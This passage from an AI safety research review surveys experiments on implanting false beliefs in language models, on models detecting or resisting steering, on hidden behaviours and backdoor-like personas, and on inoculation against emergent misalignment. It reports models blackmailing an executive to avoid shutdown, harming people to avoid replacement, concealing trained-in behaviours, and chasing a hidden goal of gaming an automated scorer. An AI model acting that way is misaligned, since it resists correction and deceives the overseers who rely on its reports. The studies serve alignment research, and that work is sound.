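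Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of disbelief by training probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. Ordinary probes classified most implanted claims as true, whether they came from a prompt or from training. Stricter probes, trained on both implanted and ordinary claims, still picked out most of the false claims. They missed only the most plausible trained-in claims, all of them about recent events.

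### Whether the model weighs its sources

To test whether a language model gives more weight to reliable sources during training, researchers rewrote the training documents. They replaced the fictional people and institutions with famous ones in one version and with believable fictional ones in another, and removed all affiliations in a third. None of these changes affected how strongly the model came to believe the claim. Putting technical language into plain words did weaken belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Direct support for the claim and agreement among the documents mattered more.

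This suggests that the model did not weigh the documents by their source. If so, the training resembles a direct edit in the respect that matters most for doubt, because the operator doesn't need the model to trust anyone. But Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models can learn to favour trustworthy-looking sources. Also, when tens of thousands of documents agree, even weak sources could together make a claim look nearly certain, which would hide differences in how much weight the model gave each one.

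### Facts that lose their source

When a fact is in the prompt, the model can see where it came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tested whether models use this information. They put false facts between special markers in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one test, the model went along with the false fact in 30% of its responses, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8%.

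Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would treat any fact between the markers as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact between the markers before the text. They then put new facts between the markers. Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the prompt, even in its reasoning.

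| Model, with a new false fact in its prompt | Belief rate on simple questions |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.09 |
| Trained on documents about 100 other facts | 0.65 |
| Trained on documents about 10,000 other facts | 0.86 |

The training never covered the facts in the test, so it can't have changed the model's prior on them. It changed how the model responds to whatever appears between the markers, which is closer to editing the observation model. The researchers chose a training setting under which the false beliefs did not appear without the markers.

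One trained model had a prompt containing the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model began its reasoning with "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995", even though the source was still in the prompt. To track where a belief came from, an agent therefore needs a stored record of the source and has to connect the belief with that record when it uses the belief.

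The trained models were also more likely to stick to the false facts when challenged. In another test, a user objected twice, the second time saying that authoritative references stated the opposite. At the end, the original model still asserted the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for a trained model. A further stage of training, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt, raised this to 55%.

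For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger used synthetic document finetuning to make 25 other models, each trained on documents about one false fact. These models had the fact in their weights, and their prompts didn't mention it. They asserted the fact as their own knowledge and held up better when challenged than the models that relied on the markers. However, the two kinds of model often performed similarly on questions about what followed from a fact.

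These results fit the earlier point about provenance. A model that presents a claim as something it remembers, rather than something it read in the prompt, has no particular source to reconsider when a user disputes the claim, and may invent supporting details instead. But the experiments don't show that losing the source makes the belief harder to dislodge, because the same training produced both changes.

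A model may also omit the citation without believing the fact. The extra training stage penalised any mention of the prompt, so it could have taught the model to stay silent about its source. To look for hidden disbelief, the researchers translated the models' activations into words and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These appeared when the original model read a false fact in its prompt, but almost never in the trained models. This suggests that training changed more than the wording of the answers, though it doesn't prove that the models believed the facts.

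Training doesn't always remove the source either. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the share of responses that acted on the fact rose to about 0.9, but the share that did so without citing the prompt stayed at or below 0.2. Trained models also tended to credit the prompt for events dated after their original training data ended. And when Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had recently been trained on something false, some could name the implanted claim. They named it about as often when told that the training had been on something true, so the claim was probably just easy to bring to mind. (Detecting steering and recovering from it are separate abilities.)

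### Side effects and the step from facts to goals

Finetuning on a single false fact can also change unrelated beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including an invented mineral called orrenite. The original model gave such invented things a probability of less than 0.01 of being real, while the models trained on one false fact gave them 0.34 on average. Their confidence in things that do exist hardly changed. Training on many facts with markers raised the figure only to 0.12.

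Most of the experiments used small models. Sutradhar and Roger worked with models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and expect belief to be harder to install in more capable ones. Slocum and colleagues tested models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and the GPT-4.1 family, and found that larger models held implanted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones. All these beliefs are about facts, and Slocum and colleagues did not test whether the method works for beliefs about what is right or worth pursuing.

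Sutradhar and Roger also ran a small test with goals. They placed their trained 27-billion-parameter model in a simulated office where it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down, and gave it one of four goals. Only the goal of putting results before ethics increased blackmail, and only when it was given as an ordinary instruction in the prompt. The model then blackmailed the executive in 23 of 60 runs, compared with 11 of 60 with no goal. When the same goal was written between the markers as a fact about the model's character, the model blackmailed the executive in 14 of 60 runs. The markers had made the model assert false facts as its own knowledge, but they had little effect when the text between them was a goal. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believed what it was told about itself.

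## Whether language models notice edits and discount them

An agent can treat an edit as evidence only if it can tell that the edit happened. Suppose an operator raises an agent's P(C), its probability that people want care, from 0.2 to 0.99. The agent detects the edit if it notices that something has been tampered with, identifies it if it works out that P(C) was changed, and corrects for it if it reduces the edit's effect on what it believes and does. Experiments on language models show that a model can have one of these abilities without the others.

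Most of the experiments use activation steering, which shifts a model's answers much as a change of prior would. They usually inject a single concept, such as bread, for one conversation, which is a much smaller change than a lasting edit to a goal.

### Asking a model whether someone has steered it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their neural networks, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Lindsey injected a word by adding its steering direction to the model's activations while the model answered.

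A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Without the requirement on order, a model that had started to talk about oceans could have inferred the injection from its own words.

| Models | Success when Lindsey injected a concept | False reports without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% at the best layer and strength | 0 in 100 trials |
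| Seven other released Claude models | Lower | 0 in 100 trials |
| Variants trained to avoid refusals | Varied | Frequent in some variants |
| Base models, before training as assistants | No higher than their rate of false reports | Fairly frequent |

A report from Opus 4.1 is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but the absence of a report is only weak evidence that there was no injection. If injections occur in half of all trials and a fifth of them produce a successful report, 44% of the trials without such a report still contain an injection. In one failed trial, the injected concept was the ocean, and the model denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

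Injecting the same concepts did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions, so the reports don't come from a general tendency to agree. But an agent may not be warned that its prior has been edited, and the model did much worse without a warning. When the prompt didn't mention injections and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

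### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, with no false reports in 30 and 50 control trials, respectively. The models named the right concept at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whereas a model that could partly read the injected concept should have made wrong guesses related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual and then guess what it is.

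Some of the apparent detection is probably a tendency to say yes to strange questions. At one setting, the steered Qwen model claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of those answers at that setting, but at many other layers it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

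Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the source of these reports inside Gemma 3 27B. They found "gate" features, which make the model answer no by default, and a very large number of "evidence carriers", which respond to injections and suppress the gates. Resetting the main gates to their normal activity during injections reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's accuracy when forced to name the concept fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, so detection and identification rely on largely different mechanisms.

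Because the model answers "no" by default, it also reports fewer injections than it can detect. After Macar and colleagues removed an activation direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so the ability to tell the difference came from later training.

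### Injections earlier in a conversation

In Lindsey's test, the injection was still active while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a fixed conversation, then switched the steering off before asking whether it detected an injected thought. The model could rely only on activations stored from the earlier text. They measured the probability the model gave to the word "yes" instead of collecting written answers.

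With a plain question, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. An added document argued that language models can introspect, explained how earlier internal states can affect later ones, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The Bayes factor of a "yes" in favor of an injection is therefore about 50 with the document and about 1.5 without it.

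The signal was stronger inside the network than in the answer. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues translated the activations of later layers into words, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. A model may therefore answer "no" even though its activations carry information about the edit.

These results depend heavily on the model and the wording. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Injections also shifted answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on some factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injections may therefore cause some of the effect by making the model less sure of its answers.

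### Whether a model can tell where a change came from

An agent can weigh an edit as evidence only if it has some idea of who made it and why. The models in these experiments often can't tell what kind of change they are reporting. In some trials, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told Qwen that they had finetuned its weights, and it detected the injections about as well as when they described the method correctly.

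Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, compared injections with ordinary text that had a similar effect. In place of an injection, some prompts told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. When the only choices were an injection or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often labelled these prompts as injections. With text manipulation as a third choice, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual, though they think training could probably teach models to distinguish injections from text manipulations.

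Lindsey found that Claude models could copy out a sentence correctly while also naming a concept injected while they read it, so they didn't simply mistake the concept for part of the text. The task didn't test whether they could tell an injected concept from one that an instruction had made prominent.

An edit can also change the information a model uses to judge it, as another of Lindsey's experiments shows. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have checked those altered activations to decide whether the word was its own. Similarly, an operator who edits both an agent's prior and its stored copy of the old odds changes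 the record the agent could use to detect the edit.

One premise of the argument that an agent won't doubt an edited prior is that the agent doesn't observe the edit. These findings weaken that premise, because a language model sometimes detects a change to its activations. They also support the first condition for treating an edit as evidence, that the agent can learn of it. They don't show that the model knows how reliable the editor is, or that it has an unedited standpoint from which to judge the edit.

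### Detecting steering without resisting it

Training can make detection much more reliable. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, finetuned seven models on 500 concepts to report and name injections, then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best model detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and none of the models reported an injection when there wasn't one.

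Rivera and Africa then tested whether five of these models could resist steering. They asked each model 150 factual questions while steering it towards a particular wrong answer, and measured how often it gave that answer.

| Model | Injections detected after training | Concepts named correctly after training | Steered to the wrong answer before training | Steered to the wrong answer after training |
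|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Every model became easier to steer after training, but this doesn't show that detecting steering makes a model more vulnerable to it. Under the strongest steering, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent, so they couldn't count as the targeted wrong answer. The trained model stayed fluent and gave that answer more often. Training also damaged Qwen 32B in other ways, raising its compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% even without steering. The training rewarded the models for reporting injections but did not teach them to answer correctly despite an injection.

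The trained detectors also mainly recognised injections similar to those in their training. When Rivera and Africa computed the steering directions by a different method, principal component analysis, Gemma detected only 1% of them. An operator could therefore steer such a model without it reporting the change by choosing a direction unlike those it was trained on.

### Recovering in the middle of an answer

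A model may also correct for steering without reporting the steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical tasks while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining how to calculate probabilities while steered towards body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and returned to probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

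Llama-3.3-70B visibly restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 responses without steering. These figures exclude any recovery the model did not announce.

McKenzie and colleagues tested what triggers the restarts by having an unsteered copy of the model continue the off-topic openings of steered answers. The copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, while the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% in the same comparison. About 95% of the copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Reading its own off-topic text is therefore enough to make the model restart, even if it hasn't detected the steering.

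A model that notices it has written about the wrong topic has evidence about its behaviour, but not access to an edited prior. To correct itself, it also needs a clear standard, such as the user's question. An agent edited to believe that people want speed would not see a fast manoeuvre as a mistake.

The model's behavior after restarting is harder to explain, because the steering is still active. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of the text after the correction in 447 recoveries, and compared it with that of other text written under the same steering.

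| Text written under steering | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| With no on-topic passage before it | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic passage that an unsteered model had written | 30.4 |
| After the model's own correction | 54.5 |

The recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest may arise because the model's own corrections provide better context than a borrowed passage, or because internal mechanisms help it resist steering. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose removal lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features did not lower it. This suggests that the features contribute to recovery, but not that they monitor for steering.

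Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track whenever it went off-topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8%. Finetuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but about the same share of restarts improved the answer.

### Lasting changes to the weights

Finetuning is closer to a lasting edit of the prior than steering is. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, 2026) collected 213 models that other people had finetuned for various purposes. They measured how each model's responses to harmful requests had changed, then asked the model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in each category of harm.

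They also trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that helps a finetuned model describe how it has changed. The table shows how often each method was right about finetuned models that the adapter hadn't seen in training.

| Method | Models based on Qwen3-14B | Models based on Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the finetuned model | 12.9% | 29.4% |
| Guessing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
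| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% |
| A simple classifier that reads the activations | 66.4% | 50.9% |
| Asking the model with the new adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% |

Without help, the models did worse than chance. The adapter made them much more accurate, though only somewhat better than always giving the most common answer. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these scores alone don't show a clear practical advantage over the classifier. The researchers trained the adapter on models whose changes they had already measured, so it is more like an outside instrument than a model noticing its own edit.

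Adapters did better with behaviours that researchers had put in on purpose. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested one on 56 models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours and trained not to disclose them. With the adapter, 50 described their hidden behaviour correctly at least some of the time. Another model had 52 behaviours that served a hidden objective, which was to get high scores by exploiting the biases of an automated scoring system. It disclosed 2 of these behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, but never described its aim of getting high scores.

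Some finetuned models can describe what they are like now. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models made harmful by finetuning rated themselves as more harmful. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that such reports can differ from behaviour, depending on the subject of the finetuning. Even an accurate report doesn't show that the model has detected an edit, because an agent can correctly report that its P(C) is 0.99 without knowing that it used to be 0.2.

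Training can also make a model trust the source of the edit more. Slocum and colleagues used generated documents to implant false beliefs in models, and asked models to rate how realistic the documents looked. The original Llama model rated many of them as highly synthetic, yet it still came to accept their claims when trained on them. After training, the models rated documents on the topic they had been trained on as more realistic than the original model had.

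### Repairing a damaged copy

A model can sometimes undo a change to weights if it has tools and a working copy of itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with random noise. The copy then solved almost no problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupted. It could run code on the copy's weights and test the copy on practice problems, but it could not read the original weights or train the copy.

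The undamaged model located the corrupted matrix in the copy and wrote new values for the damaged rows. This raised the copy's accuracy on new maths problems from 0% to 33%. The copy also recovered 83% of the original model's accuracy on image tasks not used in the repair. Three smaller models from the same family failed to repair copies of themselves.

This repair met the conditions an agent needs to correct an edit. The model had information that something had changed, and it assessed the damage using unaltered weights. Fan and colleagues also gave it graded answers, which showed whether each attempted repair worked. Those grades would not reveal an edited goal, because a copy with that edit could still solve maths problems well.

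## Where an intervention on a learned goal should act

Researchers graded the repaired Qwen copy's maths answers, but they can grade an edit to an agent's goal in the same way only if they already know which goal is right. An operator who changes an agent's goal therefore has to decide how well the change should withstand the agent's later doubts.

### Durability protects mistakes too

An operator edits an agent's prior instead of supplying evidence when the agent would distrust the evidence, misread it or take too long to collect it. The edit works only if the agent doesn't reverse it. But unless the agent can observe or remember something that distinguishes a good edit from a bad one, it will have the same doubts about both and reverse both or neither. An edit that the agent can't discount therefore lasts just as long when the operator is wrong as when the operator is right.

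Accurate messages can break this symmetry because they gradually undo only mistaken edits. But an operator who expects accurate messages has less need to edit, because the agent would learn from them anyway. The trade-off is worst when the agent misreads messages or when two hypotheses predict the same messages, which is also when an operator has the most reason to edit.

### Editing again

People can also break the symmetry from outside if they can edit the agent more than once. Suppose an agent with P(C) at 0.5 forgoes the fast manoeuvre. An operator who is 60% sure that people want speed sets P(C) to 0.01, and the agent then performs the manoeuvre at its next 20 opportunities, receiving no new information in between. Each manoeuvre is worth 10 if people want speed and −20 if they want care. If nobody can reverse the edit, the expected total is 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 400 = −40.

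Now suppose people watch the results and, after each harmful manoeuvre, have a 50% chance of noticing the mistake and restoring the old prior. A mistaken edit then lasts for two manoeuvres on average, and the expected total rises to 120 − 16 = 104. Even if people also have a 5% chance of wrongly reversing a correct edit after each manoeuvre, the expected total is still about 61.

People may still be able to change an edit that the agent cannot doubt. But they have to notice the harm it causes, which they may not if the agent wrongly believes that they want it to be careful only while someone is watching. They also have to avoid repeating the misunderstanding that led to the first edit. And the agent has to let them edit it again even when its prior is wrong, though it may have reason to resist.

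### Telling the agent

If the operator instead tells the agent truthfully who made the edit and why, an agent that still has its old odds can treat the edit as testimony. In the earlier example, this brought P(C) to 0.43 instead of 0.99. The edit has much less effect, but the agent can help catch mistakes.

Reasons for an edit help more than a name does, and an edit with sound reasons lasts longer than one without them. If the operator explains that four out of five people interviewed said "slow down" and one said "go on", the agent can count the interviews itself and move from 0.2 to 0.94. It can also check the interview notes and return to 0.2 if someone made them up.

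Truthfulness alone doesn't achieve this, because an honest operator can be mistaken. Disclosure lets the agent separate good edits from bad ones only if its trust in the operators matches their accuracy. An agent that trusts them too much will keep mistaken edits, and one that trusts them too little will discard good ones. That trust is part of the agent's observation model, which may be the part that needs repair.

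### Six places to act

| Intervention | Fault it repairs | How long it lasts | If the editor errs | What the editor must know about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence | Too little information | Until other evidence outweighs it or the agent withdraws it | The agent can correct the error | Roughly how it reads messages |
| Changed prior | A badly chosen starting point | Through every recomputation, though informative messages outweigh it | The agent learns late, or never if the prior is zero | Where it keeps the prior and what depends on it |
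| Changed observation model | Misread messages | Until someone changes it again | Each new message can increase the error | Its likelihoods, and how people really speak |
| Added hypothesis | A missing objective | It stays on the list, but its probability varies | A useless hypothesis usually does little harm | Its list, and what the new objective predicts |
| Disclosed edit | The same faults as the edit it describes | As long as the agent trusts the editor | The agent can discount the edit | Its old odds and its beliefs about editors |
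| Rule outside the inference | Harm from faults that nobody has found | As long as the agent can't or won't bypass it | Only people can correct the rule | How its decisions become actions |

Giving the agent more evidence is the safest intervention when the agent can learn from it, because the agent keeps every means of correction. Changing the observation model is the riskiest, because a mistake in it can lead the agent to treat accurate messages as support for the wrong objective.

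A rule outside the agent's inference, such as Carey's hard-coded shutdown, works without a diagnosis of the fault but can make the outcome worse. Suppose the agent must abandon the manoeuvre whenever it hears "slow down", whatever its prior. People say this four times in five if they want care and one time in five if they want speed. Compared with always going ahead, the rule saves 16 on average in the first case and loses 2 in the second, so it does better overall if the true chance that people want care exceeds one ninth. But the agent learns nothing from obeying, so the fault is still there if the rule ever fails.

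### One symptom, three causes

Suppose an agent carries on with the fast manoeuvre although someone has said "slow down" twice. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Its prior is extreme.** It reads messages correctly but started with odds of 1:1000 against care.
- **It thinks people say "slow down" by habit.** It expects the remark with probability 0.8 whatever they want.
- **C is missing.** Its list of hypotheses contains speed but not care.

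The table shows P(C) after both messages, once the operator has tried each repair and the agent has recomputed. The agent stops the manoeuvre if P(C) exceeds one third.

| Cause | No repair | Set the prior of C to 0.2 | Set the likelihoods to 0.8 and 0.2 | Add C, with that prior and those likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme prior | 0.016 | 0.8 | 0.016 | No change, since C is already there |
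| Habit, with a prior of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | No change, since C is already there |
| C missing | 0 | Nothing to edit | 0 | 0.8 |

Two tests can identify the cause without access to the agent's internals. Before anyone speaks, the operator can ask the agent how likely it thinks the message "slow down" is. The agent that blames habit will answer 0.8, and the other two about 0.2. The operator can then repeat the message. After five messages in total, the agent with the extreme prior reaches 0.51 and stops, while the one without C carries on.

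A repair to the wrong part of an agent can appear to work. If the agent attributes people's remarks to habit and the operator sets its prior to 0.99, it will stop the manoeuvre. But it will still learn nothing from "slow down" or "go on", so if people want speed, they can say "go on" a hundred times without effect. For the agent with the extreme prior, an operator might give each message a Bayes factor of 1,000. A single "slow down" would then bring the odds to even, but one mistaken "go on" would return them to 1:1000.

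### Letting people choose the prior

These repairs assume the operator knows a better prior or observation model to put in. Paul Christiano's proposal for *learning the prior*, which *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains and criticises, is for cases where nobody can write one down. A neural network has an implicit prior, because its design and training make it likelier to fit some patterns than others. Suppose one way of answering questions gives the truth, and another gives whatever looks best to the people checking. Both fit every question people can check, so which one the network learns depends on its implicit prior, which may favour the second if it is simpler.

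Christiano wants human judgement to decide instead. The method looks for a background text, Z, that states the lessons of the training data in a form people can use. People judge how plausible Z is and what it implies about each example, and the method picks the Z with the highest score:

score of Z = log of the prior people give Z + sum over examples of log P(answer | question, Z)

Suppose people find "they say 'slow down' by habit" eight times as plausible as "they mean it", which puts it 3 bits ahead. If "they mean it" predicts the data better by 5 bits, it ends up 2 bits ahead overall. People then use the higher-scoring text to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network trained on their answers learns to answer the rest as they would. The network has to generalise only between questions of the same kind, while people use their judgement to apply the lessons of the old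 data to the new questions.

The main objection concerns Z, which may not hold enough information to compete with an ordinary network if it is only a few pages that a person can read. A text the size of a library might, but people would then need another model to show them parts of it. A small part may be enough to answer one question, but people would need the whole text to judge how plausible it is. Christiano later thought that Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network. Finding Z might then amount to interpreting that network, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* discusses whether the proposal reduces to interpretability research. Beth Barnes, who also worked on the idea, has said that nobody has a version that seems likely to work.

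### Feedback that the agent can always reinterpret

Even a perfect copy of people's prior would include their mistakes. Abram Demski makes this objection in *Learning Normativity* and proposes an agent that can learn from people without taking any of their judgements as final. He bases the proposal on how children learn a language. Children hear errors, their teachers can't state all the rules, and the rules that teachers do state have exceptions, yet nearly all children learn to tell correct usage from incorrect.

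Demski asks for feedback on the agent's answers, its reasoning, how it learns values and how it learns to learn them. The agent should be able to reinterpret any of this feedback. Pearl's virtual evidence suits this aim better than Jeffrey's rule because people need only say how strong a piece of evidence is. But the agent should also be able to revise its interpretation of that evidence. It might learn that someone's feedback is worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad".

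This rules out a supervising part that corrects the rest of the agent but can't be corrected itself. It also shows a weakness in editing hypotheses by hand. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.3 to "people always want speed", 0.3 to "people want speed on weekdays" and 0.4 to "people want care". If an operator deletes the first hypothesis, the second rises to 0.43, even though the two are similar and may be wrong for the same reason. Demski wants the agent to learn from the deletion which kinds of hypothesis to distrust.

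Demski's first attempt is a system built from quantilizers. A quantilizer takes a set of options thought to be safe, ranks them by an imperfect measure of value, and picks at random from the top portion. In this system, quantilizers also choose the safe set, the measure and the size of the portion for other quantilizers, until adding another layer changes nothing.

Demski himself says the attempt fails in two ways. First, the rule for turning feedback into updates never changes, so the agent can't reinterpret what people tell it. Second, harmful programs in the starting distribution could select successors that look harmless but carry subtle faults, and then disappear. Feedback on the final system would then no longer reach the original programs.

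In the comments, one reader suggests that the agent treat its own source code as a message from its designers that could contain an error. An edited prior would then be evidence like any other. Demski replies that this fixes a particular model of communication, and the reader agrees that no theory explains how an agent would get beyond that model.

*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, also by Demski, presents the design partly as a way to recover from human error. In the discussion, Demski explains why it is hard to build. How far the agent accepts a hypothesis could depend on what that hypothesis implies about how to judge hypotheses, so an observation would have secondary effects that seem to break Bayes' rule.

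The proposal also can't avoid the trade-off, because an agent that can reinterpret every correction can explain away good ones. Demski accepts that the agent must therefore start in a benign state, so someone still has to get the starting point roughly right.

### Changing what training data teach

Developers of language models already influence how a model interprets its training. They do this to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make a model harmful in unrelated ways. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, left the faulty examples unchanged but added an instruction asking for the fault, then removed the instruction after training. When the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code but showed much less of the broader harm.

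In a simpler test, the model was trained on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capitals. When an added instruction told it to speak Spanish during training, it later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction told it to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish without capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction explains away the fault. On a Bayesian reading, a malicious assistant is much more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code that nobody asked for. If someone has asked for it, both would write it, so the Bayes factor falls towards 1. The instruction is an extra observation that changes how much the other observations count, without editing the model's prior or its likelihoods.

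The instruction must have a meaning that the model has already learned. After Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capitals had a weaker effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper on the same method, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the instructions that best elicited a fault before training were usually the best at preventing it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to elicit harmful behaviour, perhaps because the models refused.

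Wichers and colleagues also trained a model only on programs that cheated by passing the visible test and failing others. With two of their four instructions, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. But developers have to know about the fault in advance, and preliminary experiments suggest that the protection weakens with longer training. In one task, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

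The fault may also survive in a hidden form. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it claim to be Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used a particular format. After inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time when given no other instructions. When the inoculation instruction was restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives such behaviour more strongly if it produces activations close to those of the original instruction.

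Adding good examples, which is closer to giving the model more evidence, can hide a fault in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when told to format its answer like code. Training a model on its own outputs reduced the problem in some cases. In one test with GPT-4.1, the rate under the inoculation instruction was 11.6% after training on its own outputs and 21.6% after training on another model's.

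O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prepare the model before introducing the faulty data. They invented a word for a special context, trained a model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave only in that context, and then placed the faulty examples there. Outside that context, the model gave risky advice 31.5 percentage points less often than without the preparation, and broader misalignment fell by about 20 points. The result did not replicate reliably in a smaller model and a larger one. Similar prompts could still bring the behaviour back, and ordinary inoculation prompting did better overall.

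### Shaping dispositions in pretraining

Developers can also intervene before a model has learned to be an assistant. They first train it to predict a vast amount of text (pretraining), often add a shorter stage on selected text (midtraining), and then train it on conversations and rewards (post-training). In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch with different amounts of text about how AIs behave, then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

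A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered this to 31%, while adding stories and articles about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. After both models went through identical post-training and were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model trained with the added documents. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well. The documents lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points and didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

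The same experiment tests the trade-off. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the misaligned rate from 45% to 51%, but after post-training, the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one. Only the good intervention lasted, as one would expect if later training works like accurate evidence. However, the harm persisted when Tice and colleagues added the bad documents late.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that first training a model on documents can change what it learns from the same examples later. Two models were trained on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, the first by affordability and the second by American values. Both were then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model favoured cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The documents act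 like an edit to the observation model, because they determine which value a preference for cream cheese is evidence of.

Li and colleagues applied the method to models that act as office assistants and can harm people to avoid being replaced. Training on documents that explain the intended principles, and then on example conversations, cut the rate of harmful acts from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone lowered the rate nearly as much. But in one of the models, training without the documents did about as well when it used enough examples that included reasoning.

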